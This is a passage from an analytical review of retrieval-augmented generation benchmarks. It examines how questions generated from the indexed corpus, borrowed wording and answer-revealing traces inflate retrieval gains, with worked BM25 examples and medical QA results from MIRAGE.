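The same problem can affect closed-book accuracy. Kumar and colleagues derived a training set from the pipeline that produced their benchmark. Fine-tuning on it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 72.6% to 84.6% on ordinary multiple-choice questions and from 71.3% to 77.6% on questions that connect several clauses. The model may have learned about telecoms, about the style of the questions, or both. A test written by engineers would help to distinguish these explanations.

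### Text made from the test questions

Some developers add new text to the index, such as summaries, question-answer pairs or reasoning traces. This text is another version of the corpus if they make it from the corpus alone, but if they make it from the test questions, the index may contain an entry about every question in the test.

The number of entries in a retrieval index can show that it shares material with the questions. For example, each of the Argonne group's trace indexes had exactly one entry per generated question. The group told GPT-4.1 to leave out the final answer, but the rest of a trace can still reveal it.

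Suppose a question has *k* options and a trace correctly rejects *m* of the wrong ones. A model that understands nothing except those rejections can guess among the rest, with this chance of being right:

1 / (*k* − *m*)

With seven options, a model has a 14% chance of guessing correctly without a trace, 25% if the trace rules out three wrong options and 50% if it rules out five. If the trace rules out all six wrong options, the model is certain to be right, even though the trace never names the correct one.

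A trace can also reveal the answer without rejecting any options, for example if it includes the detail that treated seedlings lost "a little under a third" less leaf area. This may partly explain why the Argonne group's brief rationales raised scores almost as much as the traces that ruled out wrong options. Deleting the rejections might therefore not be enough either.

#### Finding the answer inside a trace

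Recent studies have looked for where a reasoning trace first states the answer. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had stronger models write traces and divided each trace into ten parts. They gave weaker models the first part, the first two parts, and so on, and made them answer immediately. For mathematics problems from AIME, the researchers searched the trace for the correct number. For MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions with up to ten options, they used a separate language model to look for an explicit statement of the correct answer.

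On AIME, 94.5% of the weaker models' first correct answers came after the number had been stated in the trace, whereas on MMLU-Pro 64.4% came before the answer had been stated. Cheng and colleagues attribute much of this to what the weaker models already knew, and these models did differ in accuracy before reading any of the trace.

However, the language model that checked the traces was told to give no credit for "hints, partial narrowing, or suggestive evidence." A trace that had ruled out nine of ten options would still count as not revealing the answer. Some of the 64.4% could therefore be due to elimination.

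Their results on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, show that partial answers can help a lot. A solution assigns several attributes to each of several houses. About 40% of first correct answers came before the trace contained the full solution. But when a model first got a puzzle right, the trace already contained 82.8% of the assignments on average. A check for complete answers would miss most of that help.

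Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, checked reasoning traces sentence by sentence. They found a stated answer in about 98% of correct traces for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and for logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The median position of the stated answer was 88% of the way through the GPQA traces and 89% through the LSAT traces, so deleting the last line would often leave an earlier statement of the answer in place.

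Their detector also ignored sentences that only reject options. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed answers and false alarms, was 0.75 for GPQA and 0.70 for the LSAT, where 1 is perfect. These scores are based on only 105 hand-labeled sentences.

How much a stated answer helps a weak model depends on which model wrote the trace. When weak models read partial GPQA traces by Kimi-K2-Thinking, their accuracy averaged 67.1% across all lengths, but 45.4% on the partial traces without a stated answer. For traces by OpenReasoning-32B, the figures were 67.4% and 66.0%. Partial traces without an answer also tend to be shorter, so a drop can reflect missing reasoning as well as the missing answer.

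These detectors can show that a trace reveals the answer, but a trace that passes them may still reveal it. A better check is to withhold the question, as Alkiek and colleagues did when they tested their instructions.

#### The ThinkRetrieve audit

An index can also contain text about questions nearly identical to those in the test. In *ThinkRetrieve*, Singh, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) gave small models solved problems while the models reasoned, and checked for this overlap more carefully than most.

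A filter reduced a set of about 600,000 synthetic mathematics problems to 309,609 by removing exact copies of test problems and any problem with a similarity score above 0.90 to a test problem. One removed problem asked for an exterior angle in a figure where the test asked for the interior angle. One that remained, with a score of 0.898, asked the model to expand sin³ *x* where the test asked about sin⁷ *x*.

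The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. In Singh and colleagues' audit of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the retained neighbors had a mean similarity of 0.866, not far below the cutoff. They say this is because synthetic problems cluster into familiar types. They concede that two problems can share a solution procedure even when they look different.

In a second check, the search therefore skipped any solved problem with the same final answer as the test problem. Accuracy on a subset of the test rose slightly. This is good evidence that the models weren't simply copying final answers. For traces about multiple-choice questions, a similar check would also have to skip traces that reject the other options.

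Singh and colleagues were less strict with SciQ, a multiple-choice science test. They retrieved from SciQ's own training set without filtering it, though they say it contains substantial paraphrases of the test questions. Accuracy was 0.6 to 2.1 points higher than with longer reasoning and no retrieval. These gains are small, partly because most of the models already scored above 90%, but some of the improvement may come from the paraphrases.

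### One model in several roles

The same language model may write the questions, the distractors and some of the text in the index, and then grade the results. It can then make the same mistake in more than one of these steps.

Suppose GPT-4.1 misreads the lettuce paper and marks 46% as the correct option. If it also writes a trace for the index, the trace will probably support 46%. On this question, a system that retrieves the trace would outscore a horticulturalist who knows the paper. If 5% of a benchmark's answers are wrong in this way, up to 5 percentage points of the retrieval gain could come from matching those wrong answers. Asking GPT-4.1 to grade its own questions, as the Argonne group did, might not catch these errors.

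A program can grade multiple-choice answers, so grader favoritism is mainly a problem when a model filters the questions or when answers are free text. *ResearchQA* shows the free-text case more clearly because Imran and Solanky graded answers with both a model and a program. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions, the expected answers and the lists of supporting passages. A Gemini model then graded all eight systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received a perfect 5 for factual accuracy.

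The other seven averaged at least 4.7, so favoritism could have changed their order more than their scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also chosen the sections that answers were required to cite, and the two Gemini models came first and second at citing them. A program that only checked whether quotations appeared in the paper ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro fifth.

This looks like an advantage for the model family that wrote the test, but the evidence is mixed. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest share of citations that matched the chosen passages, a measure that also depends on Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices. Imran and Solanky acknowledge that their questions and grader may both favor Gemini, and plan to use graders from other families.

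Telecom tests have a similar overlap, though they don't involve a grader. GPT-3.5 wrote and validated TeleQnA, and it was also the main model in Telco-RAG. Bornea and colleagues found that Telco-oRAG also improved Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, by an average of about 20 points on the 3GPP questions. The gain therefore doesn't depend on using GPT-3.5 to answer, although GPT-3.5 still wrote the questions.

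### A provenance checklist

A reader can use a paper's methods section, its question file and a list of what its index contains to check for each kind of overlap. The right-hand column shows these checks applied to Telco-RAG and TeleQnA.

| Check | Where to look | Telco-RAG and TeleQnA |
|---|---|---|
| Is each question's source in the index? | Source identifiers in the question file, compared with the index | Partly checkable: the index holds Release 18, but TeleQnA's question format has no field for the source document |
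| Did the question writer see the same chunks that the system searches? | Chunk lengths and splitting rules for both steps | Probably not: Telco-RAG cut the documents again and tried several lengths |
| Did a filter favor questions that the system can answer? | The share of questions kept, and the search program or model in the filter | Yes: GPT-3.5 had to answer each question from its source segment, and Telco-RAG also uses GPT-3.5 |
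| Who wrote the questions used for tuning? | The origin of the practice and training questions, and any check for near-duplicates of test questions | A language model: 2,000 practice questions followed the TeleQnA method, and the router trained on 30,000 synthetic ones |
| Does the index contain text made from the test questions? | File dates, entry counts and a search for the wording of test questions | No sign of it in Telco-RAG; Telco-oRAG also searches the web, with no described filter for copies of the public test |
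| Did one model do several jobs? | The model named at each step, from writing to grading | Yes: GPT-3.5 wrote, validated and answered the questions |
| Did people check the answers against the sources? | The instructions to reviewers and the number of questions they checked | Yes: an expert reviewed each question with its source segment |

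## How does borrowed wording help a system find the passage and pick the option?

When a question and its correct option are written from a passage in the retrieval corpus, the question's wording can lead the search program to the right chunk, and the option's wording can lead the model to the right letter. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the other. For example, a thoroughly reworded question can still have a correct option copied word for word from the passage.

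### How BM25 scores a chunk

BM25 adds up points for every word that a question and a chunk have in common. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, give the formula. With a common smoothing that keeps its first factor (IDF) from going negative, it is:

Score = sum over shared words of IDF × (*k*₁ + 1) × *tf* / (*k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L*) + *tf*)

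IDF = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5))

IDF (inverse document frequency) measures how rare a word is. *N* is the number of chunks in the index, and *n* is the number that contain the word. In an index of 100,000 chunks, a word in nearly all of them has an IDF close to 0, while a word in only one has an IDF of about 11.

The rest of the formula depends on *tf*, the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, and *L*, the chunk's length divided by the average length. *k*₁ controls how quickly repetition stops adding points, and *b* controls the penalty for long chunks. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) used *k*₁ = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4. With those values, a word that occurs once in a chunk of average length earns its IDF. A word that occurs twice earns 1.31 times its IDF, and further repetition never raises this above 1.9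 times. In a chunk of twice the average length, a single occurrence earns 0.84 times the IDF.

Suppose the sentence about lettuce seedlings is a chunk of average length in an index of 100,000 chunks on gardening. The generated question was "By how much does holding lettuce seedlings at 12 °C for nine days before planting out reduce the leaf area lost to slugs?" Someone else looking for the same fact might ask, "How much less do slugs eat if young salad crops spend just over a week in the cold first?" The table scores the chunk against both questions, using invented word counts.

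| Shared word | Chunks containing it | IDF | Points, copied wording | Points, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slugs | 250 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| lettuce | 400 | 5.52 | 5.52 | – |
| nine | 1,500 | 4.20 | 4.20 | – |
| seedlings (twice in the chunk) | 2,000 | 3.91 | 5.13 | – |
| lost | 4,000 | 3.22 | 3.22 | – |
| planting | 5,000 | 3.00 | 3.00 | – |
| 12 | 6,000 | 2.81 | 2.81 | – |
| area | 10,000 | 2.30 | 2.30 | – |
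| leaf | 12,000 | 2.12 | 2.12 | – |
| days | 15,000 | 1.90 | 1.90 | – |
| less | 20,000 | 1.61 | – | 1.61 |
| Total | | | 36.2 | 7.6 |

(The totals leave out the unit °C and words like "for" and "the", which add very little.)

A chunk on slug biology that uses "slugs" three times and shares nothing else with either question scores 8.8. It outranks the source chunk when the question is paraphrased, but falls far below it when the question copies the source's wording.

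Shared words can help a system find the passage even when the question doesn't copy a whole phrase. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, rejected any generated question that shared a run of four words with its source passage. They then had a model paraphrase the remaining questions and applied the filter again. BM25 still ranked the source chunk first for 36.3% of the final questions, which came from 200 Wikipedia articles. For questions that readers had asked about research papers, the figure was 22.7%. The index for those questions covered about 1,500 papers, which makes first place harder to reach, so wording can't explain the whole difference.

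Developers usually tell the model to write questions that make sense without the passage, as the Argonne group did. This instruction is sensible, but it makes the overlap worse. The model has to replace "the treatment" with "holding lettuce seedlings at 12 °C for nine days", and every detail it adds for clarity also serves as a search term.

The general style of the text may matter too. Huang and colleagues had Llama 3 rewrite eight document collections and GPT-4 rewrite the matching queries. With the human queries, BM25 tended to rank the human version of a document above the machine version in all eight collections. With GPT-4's queries, this tendency weakened in all eight and slightly reversed in three. Their explanation is that BM25 favors documents whose overall mix of words resembles that of the query. If so, machine-written text in an index, such as summaries or reasoning traces, could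 have a small extra advantage when a language model also writes the questions.

### Why dense retrieval is less sensitive to copied words

Dense retrieval scores a passage as a whole instead of adding up points for each word. In the dense passage retriever (DPR) that Karpukhin and colleagues built, one neural network turns the question into 768 numbers and another does the same for each passage. The score is the dot product of the two lists, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Training adjusts the networks to give higher scores to passages that answer the question, so a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* can match a passage that calls Sauron a villain.

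Exact words still have some influence. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of documents that differed only in how they wrote a name. For the question "When was Seyhun born?", one version had "Seyhun" and the other "Houshang Seyhoun". Both contained the date of birth, but across 250 such questions the retrievers gave higher scores to the version that matched the question's spelling.

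The strength of this influence depends on how the retriever is trained. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) trained a dense retriever to find the passage a sentence came from, a task close to finding the source of a copied question. When they always left the sentence in its passage, the retriever learned to match words and had almost the same accuracy as BM25. When they always removed it, the retriever never learned to use exact matches, and accuracy fell by almost 10 points. They chose to remove it 90% of the time.

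Dense retrieval can also benefit from a shared source when the wording differs, because a question about a fact is close in meaning to a passage that states it. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, studied systems that have a language model write an imaginary document and add it to the query. For about 59% of the claims in a scientific set, GPT-4o-mini's document contained a sentence that followed from the real evidence. The dense retriever found 68.4% of the evidence for those claims and 50.8% for the rest.

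Yoon and colleagues call retrieving an equivalent sentence "a much more trivial task" than finding evidence with no such hint. Part of the difference may be that well-known claims are easier to search for. Still, the difference suggests that paraphrasing a generated question reduces but does not remove the help it gives to dense retrieval.

Dense retrievers have another bias that probably helps little with generated questions about obscure results. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, found that eight dense retrievers favored passages naming an answer that the retriever's own model already rated as likely, even when the passage was about the wrong relationship. The bias could help with a question about the capital of Australia, but nothing would lead a model to predict 31% for the slugs.

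### From Cranfield to SQuAD

In the 1960s, researchers were already arguing about test questions written from the documents being searched. Cyril Cleverdon, at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, compared four ways of indexing 18,000 aeronautics documents. He asked specialists to choose a document from the collection and write a question it would answer. A search succeeded if it found that document.

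Critics, including Don Swanson in 1965, objected that such questions tend to repeat their source's wording. The test might then show how well an index matches a question to its source, but little about how well it would serve someone who had never seen the document. For the second round of tests, Cleverdon asked researchers what question had prompted the work in their recent papers. People then judged which documents in the collection were relevant to each question.

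SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions from 2016, went back to the earlier design. Its writers had a Wikipedia paragraph in front of them and wrote questions it answered. This was reasonable for testing reading, but other researchers later used the questions to test search over all of Wikipedia. Lee and colleagues warned that SQuAD has an "artificially large lexical overlap" between question and evidence. The questions in Natural Questions, by contrast, are queries people typed into Google, and annotators looked for the answers afterward.

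The difference is clear in retrieval results. In *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021) used their own software to repeat the experiments of Karpukhin and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the top 20 passages included an answer. TriviaQA consists of quiz questions whose writers knew the answer but didn't work from a given passage.

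| Test | BM25, original | BM25, replication | DPR, original | DPR, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 62.9 | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 76.4 | 78.8 | 78.9 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 71.1 | 51.6 | 52.0 |

BM25 did better in the replication than in the original on all three tests, but the order of BM25 and DPR stayed the same. In the replication, DPR leads BM25 by 16.6 points on questions from people who wanted an answer and by 2.5 points on questions from people who knew it. DPR trails by 19.1 points on questions from people who were looking at the passage.

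Borrowed wording only partly explains that last figure, since the version of DPR in the table was trained on the other datasets but not on SQuAD. When Karpukhin and colleagues trained DPR on SQuAD alone, it reached 63.2%, still below BM25. They suggest this is because the question writers saw the passage, which gives BM25 "a clear advantage", and because the questions come from only about 500 articles, which makes the training data very lopsided.

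*Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) treats the same result as evidence that dense retrieval struggles with exact wording. I think both interpretations can be true, because a retriever that is weak at matching words will be at the greatest disadvantage on questions that copy the passage's wording.

Many SQuAD questions make little sense without their paragraph, as Karpukhin and colleagues point out. A question like "Who won the game?" gives a search program few useful words to match, which helps explain why BM25 scored only 8 points higher on SQuAD than on Natural Questions. Newer generated benchmarks usually require self-contained questions, so they can have SQuAD's word overlap without this handicap.

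Developers who tune a search system on such questions may also end up with the wrong settings, because the best balance between BM25 and DPR depends on where the questions came from. Ma and colleagues combined the two methods' scores, trying weights from 0 to 2 for BM25. After they adjusted the scores to a comparable scale, the best weight was 1.30 on Natural Questions and 2.00, the top of the range, on SQuAD. The combination beat either method alone on all three tests.

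### BM25's lead on company documents

By 2026 dense retrievers were much better than DPR, yet in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that tested the Valyu agent, found BM25 well ahead. They tested systems on the same 500 questions with nested document collections ranging from 1,144 to 511,959 documents. On the largest, a system using BM25 scored 50.5% for correct and complete answers, compared with 29.9% for one using dense retrieval.

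The questions come from *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about a fictional technology company. Language models generated both the company's documents and the questions. For 360 of the 500 questions, the model worked from one document each. For the rest, it had to explore the collection or use groups of related documents.

The benchmark includes a rough test of the effect of borrowed wording, because the instructions for two large groups of questions differed in how much overlap they allowed. For the 175 "Basic" questions, the model could reuse a moderate number of keywords but not long phrases. For the 125 "Semantic" questions, it had to avoid keyword matches where possible and describe things in a roundabout way. Sun and colleagues tested both groups with BM25 and with a dense retriever from OpenAI:

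| Questions | Measure | BM25 | Dense | BM25's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Correct answers | 79.4% | 50.3% | 29.1 |
| Semantic | Correct answers | 44.8% | 32.8% | 12.0 |
| Basic | Source documents found | 77.7% | 48.6% | 29.1 |
| Semantic | Source documents found | 43.2% | 24.8% | 18.4 |

BM25's lead over dense retrieval in correct answers was less than half as large on the Semantic questions, which have less overlap, as one would expect if borrowed wording were helping it. However, its relative advantage in search didn't shrink. It found 1.6 times as many source documents as dense retrieval on the Basic questions and 1.7 times as many on the Semantic ones. The Semantic questions also contain fewer qualifying details, which makes them harder for any search method.

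Sun and colleagues suggest that dense retrievers are trained mostly on public text, which contains few internal project names or support tickets. Wang and colleagues write that enterprise questions contain "precise lexical anchors", while many wrong documents are similar in meaning but differ in version, date or decision. Both explanations are plausible, but the anchors in this benchmark aren't independent evidence of how employees ask questions, because a language model that was given the document often wrote them.

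Wang and colleagues tested the effect of wording by paraphrasing about 150 questions and running them on two of the smallest collections, where BM25 stayed 10 to 12 points ahead of dense retrieval. They didn't repeat this on the full collection, where BM25 led by about 20 points, or report scores for the same questions in their original wording. They also note that several search methods contributed to the list of correct documents. That makes the list fairer but doesn't change the wording of the questions.

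Questions generated from a corpus don't always favor BM25. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) had a model break chunks into single facts and write each question from one to four of them. On Wikipedia text, OpenAI's dense retriever found everything needed for 86.5% of the questions, while BM25 did so for 44.2%. On financial, patent and legal documents, the dense retriever led by 6 to 10 points. Questions written from separate facts may keep less of the original phrasing than questions written from a whole document, though the type of document also matters.

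Borrowed wording therefore probably explains some of BM25's lead on the company documents, but not all of it. Running the same systems on questions from employees who hadn't read the documents would give a better estimate. Such questions would probably be shorter, with fewer exact terms to match.

### Picking an option by its words

Once the source chunk is in the prompt, the model still has to choose an option. If the correct option repeats the chunk's wording and the distractors are invented, the model may be able to choose correctly just by matching words.

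Suppose the lettuce paper also contains the sentence "Cold treatment thickened the waxy cuticle and halved soluble nitrogen in the outer leaves." A language model turns this into a question about why slugs ate less of the treated plants, with these options:

- a thickened waxy cuticle and halved soluble nitrogen
- a higher concentration of bitter latex
- faster regrowth of damaged tissue
- smaller pores that release less scent

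The first option has six words besides "a" and "and", and all six appear in the chunk. The other three options share no main words with it. A short program that picks the option with the largest share of its words in the retrieved text would answer the question correctly without any knowledge of plants.

The shortcut is weaker when the distractors also use words from the passage. Four of the six content words in "A thinned waxy cuticle and doubled soluble nitrogen" appear in the chunk, so the model would have to identify the direction of each change. The effect is less clear for numerical options, because a system that retrieves five chunks may find 18% or 46% in one of the others. The model then also has to match the words around each number.

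On an independent exam, the correct option might be "tougher foliage with little food value", which describes the same result but shares none of its main words with the retrieved chunk. A model that understands the chunk can still answer. A benchmark full of copied options could therefore overstate how well a model uses what it retrieves, even if the search works equally well on both tests.

### Tests that leave out the question

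Options can reveal the answer even without a passage. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models the options from three multiple-choice tests but withheld the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model outscored a baseline of always choosing the most common answer letter, by as much as 33 points. Memorized test items alone didn't explain this. The models seemed to use relationships among the options, and could sometimes infer the missing question.

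Balepur and colleagues later studied models that reason before they answer, in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025). These models also succeeded without the questions, but their written reasoning often included attempts to reconstruct the missing question, which is less worrying than picking the longest option. A good options-only score is therefore a reason to look at the items more closely, but it doesn't prove that they are bad.

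Machine-written distractors may also contain clues to the correct option. Sun and colleagues noticed that language models fall back on recognizable patterns when they have to invent arbitrary values, and that the resulting numbers lack the irregularity of real data. For example, a measured 31% could stand out among invented values of 20%, 40% and 50%.

Clues of this kind are available with or without retrieval, so they raise closed-book accuracy and leave less room for a retrieval gain. An option copied from the source increases the measured gain instead, because the system can match it to the text only after retrieving that text. For the same reason, an ordinary options-only test can't detect the copying.

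A better test gives the model the options and the retrieved text but still withholds the question, as Alkiek and colleagues did. The retrieved text raised accuracy, but word matching may not be the reason, because a passage chosen for a question also reveals its topic. To separate these two effects, developers could run the word-counting program from the previous example on the same items. If it scored far above chance on a generated test and close to chance on an exam, copied wording would probably explain at least part of the difference in gains.

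### The paraphrase rule in exam writing

People who write school exams have long had a rule against copying wording from the teaching material. *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) compiles 31 guidelines from textbooks on testing and from research. One is to use new material and paraphrase the language of the textbook or lesson, so that the item tests more than recall. Another is to avoid clues to the right answer, such as an option that repeats words from the stem.

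The first rule is meant for students who may remember a sentence from class without understanding it. A RAG system doesn't have to remember the sentence because the search program puts it in the prompt, so copied wording is an even bigger problem in these benchmarks than in a classroom.

Telling the model to avoid phrases like "according to the text" is not enough to follow the rule, because it can leave all of the source's vocabulary in place. The writer also has to reword the correct option and give the distractors a similar amount of the source's vocabulary. Otherwise a model could learn to reject options based on how closely they resemble the text.

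### Technical terms

One objection is that technical terms have no good paraphrases. A question about hydroxyl radicals has to use that term, and a doctor looking for information would use it too. A search program that finds the right chunk by matching the term is doing what its users need.

In some fields, the legitimate overlap between a query and the passage it should find goes well beyond single terms. *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025) studies searches for paragraphs that legal texts cite, where the citing text often quotes or closely paraphrases the paragraph. In one of its examples, BM25 finds all the cited paragraphs in its top five results, while an OpenAI dense retriever finds none. Lawyers repeat the wording of earlier texts in practice, so a test that removed this overlap would be less realistic.

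*CeQe* (2026) makes a similar case for exact matching in general. A dense retriever may place Apple the company and apple the fruit close together, whereas BM25 gives extra weight to rare terms that tell documents apart. But BM25 can miss related text that is worded differently, because an abbreviation such as "NSAID" adds to a document's score only if the query and the document both use it.

Developers can remove most of a source's rare words. For *OBLIQ-IR* (2026), researchers told a language model to write search queries without the source document's names and unusual vocabulary. By their measure, 1.7% to 6.4% of names still got through. But those queries were for training a retriever to handle indirect requests, such as half-remembered speeches, while an engineer who knows a component's name would use it in the search.

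It is more useful to distinguish words that anyone asking about the subject would need from words that someone would know only from the passage. The horticulture exam question about losing lettuce to slugs wasn't written from the paper, yet it shares "lettuce", "slugs", "seedlings" and "planting" with the sentence. By the counts in the table, these four words give the source chunk 19.6 points. A chunk of general advice that used each of them twice would score 24.1 and rank higher.

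The generated question gets the same 19.6 points from those words, plus another 16.6 from "nine", "12", "days", "lost", "leaf" and "area". The extra points put the source chunk well ahead of the general advice. A grower could use some of these words, but would be unlikely to combine them all without having read about the experiment. In this example, the technical terms narrow the search to the right topic, where the borrowed details single out the one chunk that contains the answer.

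## Do gains differ between medical exam questions and questions taken from papers?

People can also write questions that lead a search program straight to one document. Many medical papers have questions as titles, and the PubMedQA benchmark uses these as test questions. In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 scored 31 points higher on PubMedQA when it could search an index that contained PubMed. On three sets of medical exam questions, searching the same index lowered its score slightly.

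Xiong and colleagues' benchmark, MIRAGE, works as a natural experiment on source leakage, although they weren't studying it. They ran exam questions and questions from research papers through the same search system. People wrote both kinds, so a language model's writing style can't explain the difference in gains. The sets also differ in other ways, including difficulty and the number of options.

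### Where the questions come from

MIRAGE has 7,663 questions in five sets. Three sets contain four-option exam questions: MedQA from the US medical licensing exam, MedMCQA from Indian medical entrance exams, and MMLU-Med from the medicine and biology parts of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The other two, PubMedQA and BioASQ, come from research literature.

Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) built PubMedQA from PubMed articles with a question mark in the title and a separate conclusion in the abstract. The title became the question, for example "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" Two M.D. candidates labeled 1,000 of these questions "yes", "no" or "maybe". One read the whole abstract and the other read it without the conclusion. They discussed any disagreement and dropped the question if they couldn't settle it. Half of the 1,000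 questions became the test set.

Jin and colleagues also used a simple rule to turn 211,300 titles that were statements into questions, but only for training. The test questions are unaltered paper titles.

Each label records one paper's finding, which Jin and colleagues describe as "not universal but context-dependent." In the statin paper, 16% of patients in the statin group developed atrial fibrillation, compared with 33% of the others, so the answer is yes. A cardiologist who answered no because larger trials had found no benefit would be marked wrong.

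BioASQ is an annual competition with expert questions about biomedical literature. MIRAGE uses 618 of its yes/no questions. One example, from *MedCite* (2025), is "Is medical hydrology the same as Spa?" The answer is in PubMed, but the question isn't an article's title.

Both datasets normally supply the relevant text with each question. Xiong and colleagues withheld it, so the system had to search for it. Their index combined the titles and abstracts of 23.9 million PubMed articles with Wikipedia, 18 medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. The system searched with the question but not the answer options, and added 32 passages to the prompt. Each PubMedQA query was therefore the title of an article that the index was meant to contain, and that article's abstract included the conclusion on which the label was based.

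### Gains on the five sets

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy and the mean gain for all six models in the study. Besides GPT-4, the study tested GPT-3.5, Mixtral, Llama 2 and two models trained on medical text, Meditron and PMC-LLaMA.

| Question set | Origin | GPT-4, no retrieval | GPT-4, retrieval | GPT-4's gain | Mean gain, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med | Exams | 89.4 | 87.2 | −2.2 | 0.0 |
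| MedQA | Exams | 84.0 | 82.8 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| MedMCQA | Exams | 69.9 | 66.7 | −3.2 | +1.3 |
| PubMedQA | Papers | 39.6 | 70.6 | +31.0 | +17.7 |
| BioASQ | Papers | 84.3 | 92.6 | +8.3 | +9.6 |

The Argonne group found a smaller contrast, with gains on the ASTRO exam about half as large as those on generated questions.

The PubMedQA gains range from 32.4 points for Mixtral to 0.2 for PMC-LLaMA. PMC-LLaMA can process only 2,048 tokens, and 32 passages of average length would come to about 7,000, so most of the retrieved text wouldn't have fit.

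GPT-4's closed-book score on PubMedQA is also strangely low, at 39.6%, when always answering "yes" would score 55.2%. The model probably often answered "maybe" when it had no study to rely on, although that is the correct answer to only about 11% of the labeled questions. Retrieval raises GPT-4's score by 31 points, but the result is only 15 points higher than always answering "yes".

The closed-book score also depends on the test setup. Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering*, gave GPT-3.5 the same 500 questions and reported 49.8% without retrieval, compared with 36.0% in the study by Xiong and colleagues. The scores with retrieval were much closer, at 71.0% and 67.4%. GPT-3.5 therefore gained 21 points in one study and 31 in the other, mostly because the closed-book scores differed.

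### Changing the index

Xiong and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 with each document collection separately. The ranges in this table cover six search methods.

| Index | PubMedQA | BioASQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 74.3 | 65.0 |
| PubMed | 54.8–69.0 | 75.7–88.5 | 63.7–66.7 |
| StatPearls | 23.2–30.6 | 57.8–61.2 | 64.7–67.5 |
| Textbooks | 25.6–31.0 | 55.5–61.3 | 65.9–67.4 |
| Wikipedia | 22.2–31.0 | 66.8–76.2 | 63.5–66.0 |

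On PubMedQA, only searching PubMed raised the score above its closed-book level. Searching any of the other collections lowered it, perhaps because irrelevant text made the model more likely to answer "maybe". BioASQ shows nearly the same pattern, except that one search method produced a small gain from Wikipedia. The MedQA score changed little whichever collection the model searched.

The search ranked the source abstract first for 79.6% of PubMedQA questions. GPT-3.5 did well with only the top-ranked passage, and its accuracy fell as Xiong and colleagues added more. But on the exam questions, retrieving eight or fewer passages could make the model less accurate than no retrieval, and accuracy generally rose as the number increased to 32. One would expect this if a single abstract contains the answer to a PubMedQA question, while useful information for an exam question is spread across several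 passages or ranked low.

SPECTER, a dense retriever trained to compare articles with each other rather than with queries, scored lowest with PubMed, at 54.8%. The other five methods scored at least 65.6% with the same index. Having the source in the index is therefore not enough if the retriever doesn't find it.

However, replacing PubMed with textbooks removes the source article along with any other trials of statins before heart surgery, which might have supported the same answer. Separating the two effects would require removing only the source articles from PubMed.

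### Later tests with other indexes

In *SEMA-RAG*, Huang, Chen and Cheng (2026) tested newer models on the same five question sets, using an index of textbooks and StatPearls but no PubMed. One system they tested was MedRAG, the retrieval software Xiong and colleagues released with MIRAGE. The table compares MedRAG's mean gains in the two studies.

| Question set | Index with PubMed, six older models | Index without PubMed, five newer models |
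|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med | 0.0 | +6.6 |
| MedQA | −1.8 | +7.3 |
| MedMCQA | +1.3 | +1.5 |
| PubMedQA | +17.7 | +3.6 |
| BioASQ | +9.6 | −0.6 |

Without PubMed in the index, the large gains on questions from papers disappeared, and MedQA gained more than PubMedQA. The comparison is rough because the models differ. One of the newer models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an oddly low closed-book score on the exams and gained 18 points on MedQA. Excluding that model, the mean gains would be 4.6 points on MedQA and 3.5 on PubMedQA, so MedQA's lead would be much smaller. But the drop in gains on PubMedQA and BioASQ doesn't depend on that model.

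Ngo and colleagues compared Google search with a combined index that included PubMed. GPT-4o's score on PubMedQA rose from 52.6% to 71.2% with 20 documents from the index, but only to 54.4% with 20 from Google. Google can also find many medical papers, so the availability of documents doesn't fully explain the difference. In both conditions, the system searched for topics that a language model had derived from the question, so the paper's title may have been less useful as a query. For Google, the system also summarized the pages it found, and a summary could have left out the conclusion.

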